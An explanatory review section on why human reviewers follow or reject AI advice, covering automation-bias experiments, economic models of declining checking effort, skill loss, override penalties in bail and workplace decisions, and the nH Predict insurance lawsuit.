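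Doctors may also benefit too little from a good AI adviser. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians written cases and let half of the physicians use the language model GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

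Some of those physicians may have seen a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 and rejected it. Others may never have obtained one, because they did not know how to prompt the model. The physicians in the Pakistan trial were given recommendations to read. This difference may partly explain why the first group seemed to gain little from good advice, while the physicians in Pakistan lost a lot from bad advice.

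Kahn and colleagues report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, occurring in about 45% of trials for both cadets and the public. This figure looks too high. The cadets' share is 229 of 516 trials, but only about 258 of those trials came with correct advice. Taken literally, the figure would mean that cadets refused almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes many trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. The experiment therefore supports the finding that cadets resisted bad advice better than the public did, but provides little evidence of how often either group refused good advice.

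No experiment here shows which error is more common in general. But when the adviser is more accurate than the person, the person has more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan applications, the person and the adviser disagreed in 260 cases, and the adviser was right in 180 of them. Someone who rejected the good advice in 20% of those 180 cases and accepted the bad advice in 20% of the other 80 would make 36 errors of the first kind and 16 of the second, so an employer that counted only accepted bad advice would miss most of the errors.

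People may also follow advice when it matches a stereotype about a group and discount it otherwise, a tendency that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) named "selective adherence". Even unbiased advice can lead to discrimination if officials act on warnings about one group and overlook the same warnings about another. In the researchers' three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert.

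Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found selective adherence in their experiment with 904 members of the public, where it was about as strong for human advice as for the algorithm's. They did not find it when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They suspect that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud. This explanation is plausible but untested.

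In the hiring experiment, by contrast, participants followed the biased AI about as readily when it contradicted racial stereotypes as when it matched them. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them showed the opposite of selective adherence. They largely resisted extreme recommendations that matched the stereotypes, perhaps because they recognised the bias, but followed equally extreme ones that contradicted them.

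### Why the rates differ so widely

*AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring, reports some of the highest rates outside the hiring experiment. When shown only the AI's suggested answer, tutors followed wrong suggestions 66% of the time and online workers 75.5%. These rates include people who would have made the same mistake without the AI. The rate was lower in a group that saw no AI suggestions, so the suggestions caused some of the errors.

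| Experiment | People | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Correct first judgements overturned, out of all aided estimates | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets | Switches to wrong AI advice, out of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Young members of the public | Switches to wrong AI advice, out of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% |
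| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Wrong figures approved, depending on the type of error | 18% to 69% |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutors | Decisions that matched a wrong AI suggestion | 66% |
| *AI Knows Best?* | Online workers | Decisions that matched a wrong AI suggestion | 75.5% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Shortlists favouring the group that an extremely biased AI recommended | 85% to 91% |

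The lowest rates come from the two experiments that recorded a judgement before showing the advice, which let them exclude people who were already wrong. People may also be reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. The experiments differ in too many other ways for the table to show how much each reason contributes. But the 7% rate may be too low for an employer whose staff see the AI's score as soon as they open a file.

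The kind of error matters at least as much. The same online workers, doing the same task, approved 18% of garbled numbers and 69% of errors that broke a rule. To catch a garbled number, they only had to compare two figures on the screen, but to catch a broken rule they had to understand what the figure meant. The racial bias in the hiring experiment was even harder to detect, because no single CV contained evidence of it. The rate at which people follow wrong advice in an experiment therefore depends largely on which errors the experimenters choose to plant.

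Experimenters also choose how often the adviser fails. It was wrong in half of the trials with the cadets and in half of the cases given to one group of physicians in Pakistan. Four of the seven figures on which Beck and colleagues scored their online workers were wrong. Few employers would keep a product that failed so often. Frequent errors may make people suspicious, in which case these experiments understate how readily staff accept the rare mistakes of a good system. But the online workers did about equally well whether the first three figures they saw were all correct or all wrong, so suspicion does not always develop quickly.

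Expertise seems to help, but not reliably. Tutors followed fewer wrong suggestions than online workers, and pathologists with more years of experience gave the AI less weight. Giving it less weight is not the same as better judgement, because it also means taking less of its good advice. The physicians in Pakistan still followed some wrong advice after general training in AI. Such training may even make results worse. McGlauflin (2023) reported on an experiment by the consulting firm BCG in which a 30-minute introduction to ChatGPT worsened people's results on a business problem, reportedly because of overconfidence.

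The stakes in all these experiments were low, since no patient received the wrong treatment and no applicant lost a job. Real consequences might make people check more carefully. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered did not, but it was only 75 pence and nine out of ten workers could not win it, so it is weak evidence of how a doctor who could harm a patient would behave. Higher stakes might also make people more likely to follow the AI, if they expect more blame for a mistake made by going against its advice than for one made by following it.

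### What laboratory rates mean for an employer

The number of bad decisions that reach an organisation's customers or applicants depends on both how often the adviser is wrong and how often reviewers accept its errors. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 500 of 10,000 applicants, and a recruiter reviews every rejection. If the recruiter accepted errors at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, about 42 of them would stay rejected. At the online workers' rate for errors that broke a rule, 345 would. The experiments don't show which figure is closer to the employer's own, because neither group was reviewing job applications.

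The experiments are more useful for their comparisons than for their rates. When researchers assign people at random to good or bad advice, they can be fairly confident that the advice caused the difference in results. The trial in Pakistan and the hiring experiment are both evidence that a human reviewer is not an independent check on the adviser, because the advice changes what the reviewer decides. For example, if software misses 10% of good applicants and a recruiter working alone misses 20%, an employer cannot assume that the two together will miss only 2%. That calculation holds only if their errors are independent and either of them can advance an applicant the other rejected.

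The contrast between types of error probably also holds outside the laboratory. A reviewer can catch a wrong date on a CV by reading it, but would have to compare the results of many applicants to notice that everyone from a certain background is scored slightly too low. For each likely error, an employer can therefore ask whether the reviewer's file contains the evidence needed to spot it and whether the reviewer has time to look.

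No experiment in the table lasted long enough to show what happens after months of routine use. Staff may learn where a system tends to fail, especially if they find out how their decisions turned out, but they may also stop checking its advice. The experiments also left out managers who expect quick approvals, colleagues who can give a second opinion and applicants who complain. An employer that wants to know how often its own staff follow wrong advice has to include cases where the AI is known to be wrong among the ordinary ones, then compare the results with those of reviewers who judge the same cases without the AI.

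## Why checking weakens as the adviser improves

A reviewer with a good adviser may read dozens of correct recommendations before reaching a wrong one. Economists have shown that such a reviewer may stop checking even without the psychological causes of automation bias, because checking takes effort and rarely changes the result.

### The contracting paradox

Suppose an insurer pays a claims assessor a bonus, b, for every claim that turns out to be settled correctly. An AI adviser proposes each settlement and errs with probability e. A check costs the assessor c in time and effort and always finds the error. An assessor who approves the proposal unread can expect to earn (1 − e)b, while one who checks earns b − c for certain. Checking therefore pays only if:

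b ≥ c/e

If a check costs an assessor 1 dollar, the bonus for a correct result has to be at least 10 dollars to make checking worthwhile when the adviser errs on 10% of claims, and at least 100 dollars when it errs on 1%. The bonus rises because the insurer sees only the result, so in the second case an assessor who never checks would still collect the bonus on 99 claims out of 100.

This is a simplified form of the "human-AI contracting paradox" that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described in 2025. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general version in which the worker chooses how hard to check. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns and a growing burden on the worker. The final result is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses the error, so an AI that errs 1% of the time and a worker who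 catches 60% of its errors produce a wrong result in 0.4% of cases. Yin and colleagues prove that if the employer pays for each correct result, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort rises at least in proportion to 1/e as the AI's error rate, e, falls.

The proof assumes that the employer cannot observe effort and that pay cannot fall below zero. If the insurer could fine the assessor 100 dollars for each wrong settlement, the assessor would have the same reason to check and the insurer would pay far less, but few employees would accept such a contract. Paying a bonus for each error-free batch also helps. At a 1% error rate, a bonus of about 158 dollars per 100 claims, or 1.58 dollars per claim, would be enough to make checking worthwhile for the assessor. At 0.1%, the bonus would have to be about 10.50 dollars per claim, so the problem returns as the adviser improves. The scheme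 would also be harsh if checks sometimes missed errors, because one miss would cost the assessor the whole bonus.

Yin and colleagues propose paying assessors to correct planted errors instead. If the insurer secretly gave the assessor a wrong proposal on 5% of claims and paid 20 dollars for each one corrected, each check would earn the assessor 1 dollar on average, however reliable the AI became. This works only if the insurer knows the right answers to the planted claims and the assessor can't recognise those claims.

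According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon conclude that even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results, firms may rationally limit their use of AI, rely on it alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Bastani and Cachon also find that errors are cheaper to control when people can tell where to expect them. Suppose an adviser makes errors on 1% of claims, all among the tenth that involve foreign documents. The error rate within that tenth is 10%, so a bonus of 10 dollars on those claims is enough to get the assessor to check them, and the rest can go unchecked.

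The problem also arises outside routine review. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. In their model, better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so the firm has to pay the worker more to prevent shirking.

### Keeping the decision with a person

People also make an effort because they want a say in the outcome. In 2020 the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled a firm that can give a decision to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices match the firm's interests more closely, but the person can learn about the options. The person will make that effort only if what they learn is likely to affect the decision. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm that needs this effort is more likely to let the person decide and to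 invest less in the AI's reliability.

An invented example shows how this can be rational. Visiting suppliers takes a purchasing manager 1 unit of effort, and picking the best one is worth 5 units to the manager. If the AI settles 90% of purchases and leaves the manager the 10% it cannot handle, a visit is worth only 0.5 units on average, so the manager doesn't go. If the AI settles 70%, a visit is worth 1.5 units and the manager goes. The firm then gets an informed choice on 30% of purchases instead of an uninformed one on 10%. The firm gains if an uninformed choice does more than three times as much damage as the manager's own preferences do.

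The model concerns an AI that makes the decisions, but an AI adviser could have the same effect if managers know that their superiors nearly always follow its advice. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) quotes Athey as saying that "organizations need to change the way they motivate people" when AI does part of their jobs.

### Evidence that people check less

The most direct test is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability, which could be checked against real test scores from an OECD survey. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with better AI spent less time on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those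 with weaker AI. Those with the weaker AI also learned to work with it and improved.

These results came mainly from experienced recruiters. They could improve on a weak adviser's recommendations, but their own judgement was a disadvantage when the adviser was perfect. The experiment shows that a better adviser can lead to worse decisions. It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary hiring, where recruiters judge many qualities at once and nobody tells them how good their software is.

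In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) also found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The same people still gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

Better incentives may solve only part of this problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to AI hardly ever declined to answer, and were right about a third as often as those without it. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, participants followed the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

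### How AI changes the job itself

An employer that finds careful work too expensive to encourage may stop asking for it. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model an employer who cannot observe whether a worker does careful or merely passable work. Careful work always produces a good result, while passable work does so only sometimes. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier, which widens the gap in effort between the two.

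Suppose a good result is worth 100 dollars to the firm, and a worker achieves it 80% of the time with low effort and always with high effort. High effort costs the worker 10 dollars and low effort 6. To make high effort worthwhile, the firm must pay at least the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate, which is 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20 dollars per good result. The firm keeps 80 dollars and the worker gains 10. Now suppose AI cuts the cost of high effort to 9 dollars and of low effort to 2. The payment needed for high effort rises to 7 ÷ 0.2, or 35 dollars, which would leave the firm with 65. The firm does better to pay 2 dollars for low effort and earn 78 on average. Although AI has made both levels of effort easier, the firm is 2 dollars worse off and the worker 10.

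The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI makes passable work easier by more than it does careful checking. If AI made both easier by the same amount, for example by highlighting the evidence for each claim, the gap would stay at 4 dollars and the firm would have no reason to change the job. Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies in which AI helped weaker workers most. Those studies are suggestive, but they don't directly measure the effort that careful work takes.

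*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to AI and check the output, or hand it over unchecked. In the main model, workers know how accurate the AI is and have no bias, but they gain and lose less from the outcome than their employer does. The benefit of a check is proportional to the AI's error rate, so when accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, errors fall from 35% to 5% and checking becomes one-seventh as valuable. Other things equal, a worker would have to be seven times as good at spotting errors for even a little checking to remain worthwhile. Workers near such a threshold can change their behaviour abruptly, so an employer may not see a gradual decline in checking first. Workers who are good at spotting errors become more valuable with AI, but others may delegate too much and become less valuable.

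Spending less time on each case can also be beneficial. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) assume that workers have limited time and can use the time they save to complete more projects. Under this assumption, better AI always raises total output if workers judge its ability accurately. If they overrate it, they cut their effort too far, and over some range of AI ability, improving the AI lowers output. Underrating the AI slows the gains but does not reverse them. Even well-informed workers may put less effort into each project than the firm would like, because the firm pays to run the AI on every project, so it prefers fewer projects done more carefully.

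### Loss of skill

These models treat a worker's ability to find errors as given. If that ability fades with disuse, checking becomes slower and less reliable just as it becomes less rewarding.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors at several centres began using it. Andreas Bauer reports in *The Institutional Window* (2026) that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. If AI caused the drop, even very experienced people can lose skill. But the study was observational, and a change in patients or workload could have contributed. Other researchers have disputed that AI was the cause, and the study now carries a formal correction. The figures also exclude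 examinations done with AI, so they do not show that patients as a whole were worse off.

An experiment can establish cause more firmly. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support*, Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) asked people online to solve a series of logic puzzles. One group had a machine-learning aid that was withdrawn without warning halfway through, while a comparison group worked unaided throughout. Once the aid was gone, the first group lacked the skill that the comparison group had developed. Performance fell most among those who had trusted the aid most blindly. These participants were beginners who failed to learn, so the experiment is better evidence about training new staff than about whether experts forget.

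In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect among high-school students, who did worse in mathematics on their own after practising with unrestricted access to GPT-4. A version with safeguards for learning largely removed the harm. The loss therefore depends on how people use the tool. An employer could, for instance, have trainees attempt cases before they see the AI's answer.

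Managers' judgement is harder to measure than puzzle scores. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of how generative AI affects managers' practical wisdom, meaning what they learn from experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath summarises it in *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). Under this theory, managers facing intense time pressure may use AI as a shortcut and gradually lose the habit of asking questions and seeking other views. Managers who must justify their decisions may instead improve, because they have to fill the gaps in the AI's explanations. The theory is plausible, and researchers could test it by comparing managers with different deadlines and different requirements to justify their decisions, but it is not evidence that managers' judgement has declined.

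Other theoretical work suggests that the damage could grow. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that firms that automate junior work also remove the training that produces future experts, and so run short of people who can check the AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that long use of AI weakens the abilities that human oversight depends on. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) model this feedback between AI use and skill and find that it can be enough to produce a productivity paradox.

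Andreas Bauer estimates that, to keep their skill constant, people need to practise on 75% of cases in software development, assuming AI fails 30% of the time, and 92% in radiology, assuming it fails 10% of the time. People therefore need more practice when AI is more reliable, which would cancel much of the time it saves. However, Bauer assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. Radiologists also learn from ordinary scans, so the true requirement is probably lower.

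### When less checking is efficient

Checking every case wastes money when errors are rare and cheap to correct. If 1% of cases contain an error and each check costs $1, an insurer spends $100 on checking for each error it finds. If a wrong settlement costs only $30 to correct, it is sensible for the assessor to approve every case without reading it.

Dell'Acqua's theoretical model illustrates the same point, although he uses it to show the danger of good AI. The worker in the model can always reach the right answer by making an effort, but does so only when the AI's answer is doubtful enough to justify it. Accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless, because the worker always makes the effort, and when the AI never errs, but it is lower in between. However, the worker skips a check only when the effort outweighs the worker's expected loss from an error. The lower accuracy is therefore harmful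 only if mistakes harm the employer or a customer more than they harm the worker.

The contracting paradox usually leaves a range of errors that are worth catching but too expensive for the firm to pay people to catch. At a 1% error rate, the insurer in the first example has to offer a bonus of 100 dollars on every claim, while the checks prevent one wrong settlement per hundred claims. The bonus is worth paying only if a wrong settlement costs the insurer more than 10,000 dollars.

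| Adviser's error rate | A 1-dollar check is worth its cost if an error costs more than | The bonus is worth its cost if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $10,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

These figures assume that the employer pays a separate bonus for each correct claim and does not cut basic pay to offset it. They show that an employer's decision to stop paying for checks is weak evidence that the checks were not worth making.

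The error rate alone can also mislead, because an adviser may improve mainly by eliminating small mistakes. If the rate falls from 10% to 1% while the average cost of an error rises from 50 dollars to 5,000, the expected loss per case rises from 5 dollars to 50. Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the firm, such as a rejected applicant or a patient. The firm will then check too little even if its staff do exactly what it wants. Legal liability can make the firm pay for that harm, but De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) find that making those who operate AI liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor it.

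Correlated errors strengthen the case for some checking. If software misreads a common type of payslip, it will make the same mistake on every application that contains one. The first check to find the fault lets the lender correct all the other affected applications, so its value goes far beyond the single loan being checked. A reviewer who earns a bonus on one file at a time has no reason to consider that wider benefit.

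Repeating the same kind of check will not find errors that the AI and the reviewer share. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) models people who combine their own evidence with an AI's. It shows that a more capable AI can make a worker less accurate if the worker overlooks how much of that evidence is the same. Suppose a payslip gives a loan officer 80% confidence that an applicant can repay, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI reads the same payslip and gives the same odds. An officer who treats the two judgements as independent multiplies the odds to reach 16 to 1, or 94%, although the AI has added no new evidence. Catalini and colleagues warn of similar false confidence when firms use one AI to check another, because the two may share blind spots.

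In the data Ozdaglar analysed, AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. In that analysis, letting the AI decide alone was the better choice with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models. Where that is true, paying people to review every answer may make the results worse.

An employer can judge whether errors are rare enough only if it knows the error rate, which is hard to learn for decisions such as rejecting an applicant. A system can also get worse when conditions change, and its users may not notice. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial from November 2026 in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only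 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked. Few real systems fail so completely, but a smaller decline would probably be harder to notice.

A firm can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of cases. If careful reviewers examine 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the rate of errors those reviewers can detect is below 1%. At a dollar a check, this costs 300 dollars, whether the firm handles ten thousand cases a year or a million. The firm has to repeat the check whenever the software or the kind of case changes, and keep some reviewers skilled enough to recognise errors.

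## How a recommendation becomes hard to refuse

Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority shows how much control a busy manager can lose. A superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. At least one project would be disastrous, so a superior who has learned nothing approves the subordinate's proposal rather than pick one blindly.

In the model, the superior becomes informed about the projects with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, the subordinate's proposal goes through. Suppose a regional manager properly investigates 20% of decisions and the subordinate knows the options in 90%. The manager then decides in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72%. In the other 8%, neither knows enough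 and nothing happens. If a heavier workload cuts the manager's share to 5%, the subordinate's rises to about 86%. The manager still has the same formal authority, because she can reverse any proposal.

The arithmetic is the same if the subordinate is an AI adviser. The adviser has a proposal ready in almost every case, but its user has time to investigate only a few.

The analogy also fails because the subordinate in the model has its own interests, such as perks, a better career or an easier job. It may propose a project that serves those interests, and it works harder to find good projects when the superior is less likely to interfere. Aghion and Tirole see this extra initiative as one of the main benefits of giving up control. Software does not try harder when its proposals are accepted. An organisation that accepts an AI adviser's recommendations without examining them saves time, but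 it gets no extra initiative in return for the control it loses.

The advice can still reflect the interests of the people who built, bought or configured the system, and these may conflict with the user's. For example, a finance department may have set up a purchasing tool to find the lowest price, while the manager who uses it cares more about avoiding late deliveries. The manager may find this conflict harder to notice than a colleague's ambition.

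In the model, an informed superior always chooses the project she prefers, so it also cannot explain why a manager who has investigated a case and thinks the recommendation is wrong might approve it anyway.

### The price of an override

A doctor who skips a test and misses a disease may be in more trouble if the software had recommended the test. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this idea in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, where an error is worse for the person who makes it if they overrode the recommendation.

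Suppose there are two options, and choosing the wrong one normally costs the person 1. If the person overrode the recommendation to choose it, the error costs 1 + d. After considering all the evidence, including the recommendation itself, the person thinks the adviser is wrong with probability p. Following the advice then has an expected cost of p, and overriding it has an expected cost of (1 − p)(1 + d). Overriding is the cheaper choice only if:

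p > (1 + d)/(2 + d)

| Extra cost of an error after an override (d) | How sure the person must be that the adviser is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 8 | 90% |

At d = 3, someone who is 70% sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it. Over 100 such cases, this produces about 70 errors, whereas overriding would have produced about 30. The person knows the advice is probably wrong but follows it because they would face worse consequences for a mistake of their own. This is not automation bias, because they have not given the advice too much weight as evidence. Teaching them about the software's weaknesses would therefore do little good.

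The penalty matters most in doubtful cases. Someone certain that the adviser is wrong will override it however large the penalty is, because they expect to make no error. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than having none, for instance if the penalty is very large and the adviser knows much less than the person. But the penalty can improve decisions if the person's goals differ from the organisation's, as when a recruiter wants to hire friends.

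Part of the penalty may be psychological. If people treat the recommendation as their starting point, a bad result after an override feels like a loss compared with what they would have had if they had complied. In the model, someone who feels such losses twice as strongly as gains behaves as if d were 1, so they override only when at least 67% sure.

### Evidence from bail decisions

It is hard to tell whether people follow a recommendation because it is informative or because refusing it has bad consequences for them. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separates these two explanations with data on bail in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013. Judges there could already see a prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The method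 of calculating risk stayed the same, so the recommendation contained no new information about the defendant.

Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Some of this increase may not be due to the recommendation, because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which Albright estimates they had been using in only about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

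Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation can share the blame with its designers if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit this explanation but don't show the judges' motives. Some judges may instead have taken an official recommendation as an instruction.

Elections provide another test because they change the judge's situation without making the advice more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or were rearrested. The judges were probably responding to the political consequences of a mistake.

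### How organisations set the price

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a fixed loss, k, that a person incurs for every override, even a correct one. If the loss from an ordinary error is still 1, the person overrides only when p exceeds (1 + k)/2. At k = 0.5, they must be more than 75% sure that the adviser is wrong. If k is above 1, they will approve a recommendation even when they know it is wrong.

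Many office procedures require the same extra work to change a recommendation, however small the change. If a form already contains the recommended value, changing it may mean opening a new screen, writing an explanation and getting a supervisor's signature. Overriding the recommendation may take so long that even a confident employee decides it isn't worth the trouble.

The extra time matters more when staff have throughput targets. Suppose a clerk has to close 40 cases in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, and each override adds 15 minutes of paperwork. Four overrides take an extra hour and put the clerk five cases behind. A manager who sees only the number of closed cases may conclude that the clerk is slow.

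A supervisor who audits every override adds the same burden to each one, while a supervisor who audits only overrides that end badly increases d. In both cases, if the supervisor never audits accepted recommendations, agreeing with the software is the safer choice for the employee.

People who override a recommendation often risk blame mainly for one kind of error. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily if all the assessments were favourable. A manager who hires someone against the software's advice may be blamed if that person fails, but one who rejects a recommended applicant runs little risk, because nobody will see how well the applicant would have done. Similarly, a doctor is less likely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary test than for missing a disease.

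Making recommendations harder to override can be sensible. Requiring a written explanation discourages careless overrides and leaves a record that others can check. In the 2017 study of job tests by Hoffman and others, managers who overrode the algorithm hired people who left sooner, so making overrides harder might have improved their decisions. Such requirements do harm when they also deter overrides that would have been right.

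### Assistant, arbiter or manager

Similar software can be easy to refuse in one workplace and very hard in another. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers and identified three roles AI played in their jobs.

The six doctors saw AI as an assistant that suggested diagnoses or flagged possible abnormalities on scans. They considered checking and rejecting its output a normal part of their work.

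The software acted as an arbiter for the five finance workers. It approved or refused loans, and the workers had to explain its decisions to customers. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. They thought the software did not account for this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result.

The other five worked in management settings, in jobs ranging from crew member at a multinational chain to recruiting director. For them AI acted as a manager, in that people were expected to follow its output and had to justify departing from it. The recruiting director's team could formally reject the software's recommendation, but "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". This pressure to justify a departure resembles the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, although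 the software is still officially an adviser.

Lee and colleagues call the resulting problem an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers answer for outcomes that the AI has partly or wholly decided. Their sample is too small to show how common this is. Each role also came from a different kind of work, so the interviews cannot separate the effects of role and industry. Workers did not always obey an AI manager. One crew member said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspection, then went back to doing what they preferred.

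*'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) studied what people do when they must present an AI's decision to a client and cannot easily overrule it. At a large German bank, loan consultants entered a customer's details, and software approved or rejected the loan. For rejections it also produced a page of reasons, which the consultants often found baffling. Many kept this page from the customer and offered reasons of their own. One consultant said it was convenient to mention a new income threshold, since the customer had no way of knowing whether it was true. Customers were often puzzled and unconvinced, and those who never saw the page could not dispute the software's reasons.

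Seed sorters at a biotechnology company at first hid the AI's role in the same way. A machine now separated good seeds from bad ones immediately, so the sorters could not overrule it. But they worked closely with the company's supply managers, who kept asking for more specific explanations. The sorters studied the machine's images until they could relate them to how the seeds would grow, and the managers came to rely on their advice. One sorter admitted that he or she sometimes disagreed with the machine but then heard from buyers that the seed was good. The sorters had less control because they could no longer override the sorting, but the sorting was not necessarily worse.

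Recruiters at a consumer-goods company welcomed an AI that chose job candidates. Senior managers had often dismissed the recruiters' judgement, so the recruiters openly displayed the AI's scores and graphs to support its choices. Managers who want to know whether staff can refuse a recommendation should therefore also ask whether staff want to refuse it.

### nH Predict and American health insurance

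nH Predict is a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility, based on what happened to similar patients. naviHealth, part of the American insurer UnitedHealth, uses it for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the government's Medicare benefits. In a lawsuit filed in November 2023, patients and the estates of patients who have died allege that the company used the tool in place of doctors to deny care.

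According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, an employee could keep one patient longer but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* adds that, according to the complaint, the company disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the projections. Neither the reported goal nor the alleged discipline is a court finding.

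UnitedHealth Group disputes the central accusation. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that care coordinators (nurses, therapists and other licensed staff) may approve coverage but not deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators, by this account, use the tool to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs to stay.

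Even if this account is accurate, the estimate could affect coverage. A patient whose review falls on day 14 could lose coverage a week earlier than one whose review falls on day 21, even if the physician who makes the decision has never seen the estimate. How often this happens depends on how freely coordinators depart from the suggested dates. A target for staying near the projections, if there was one, would discourage them from choosing other dates.

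In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law pre-empts them. Two contract claims survived, both about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators, and about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order does not establish what those documents show, and it leaves the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

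The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The cause of the increase is uncertain, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as the software and the denial rate alone doesn't separate their effects.

The case was unresolved in August 2026. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers opposed the company's attempt to add a late defence. Expert reports and motions on whether the case could proceed as a class action were still to come.

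### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

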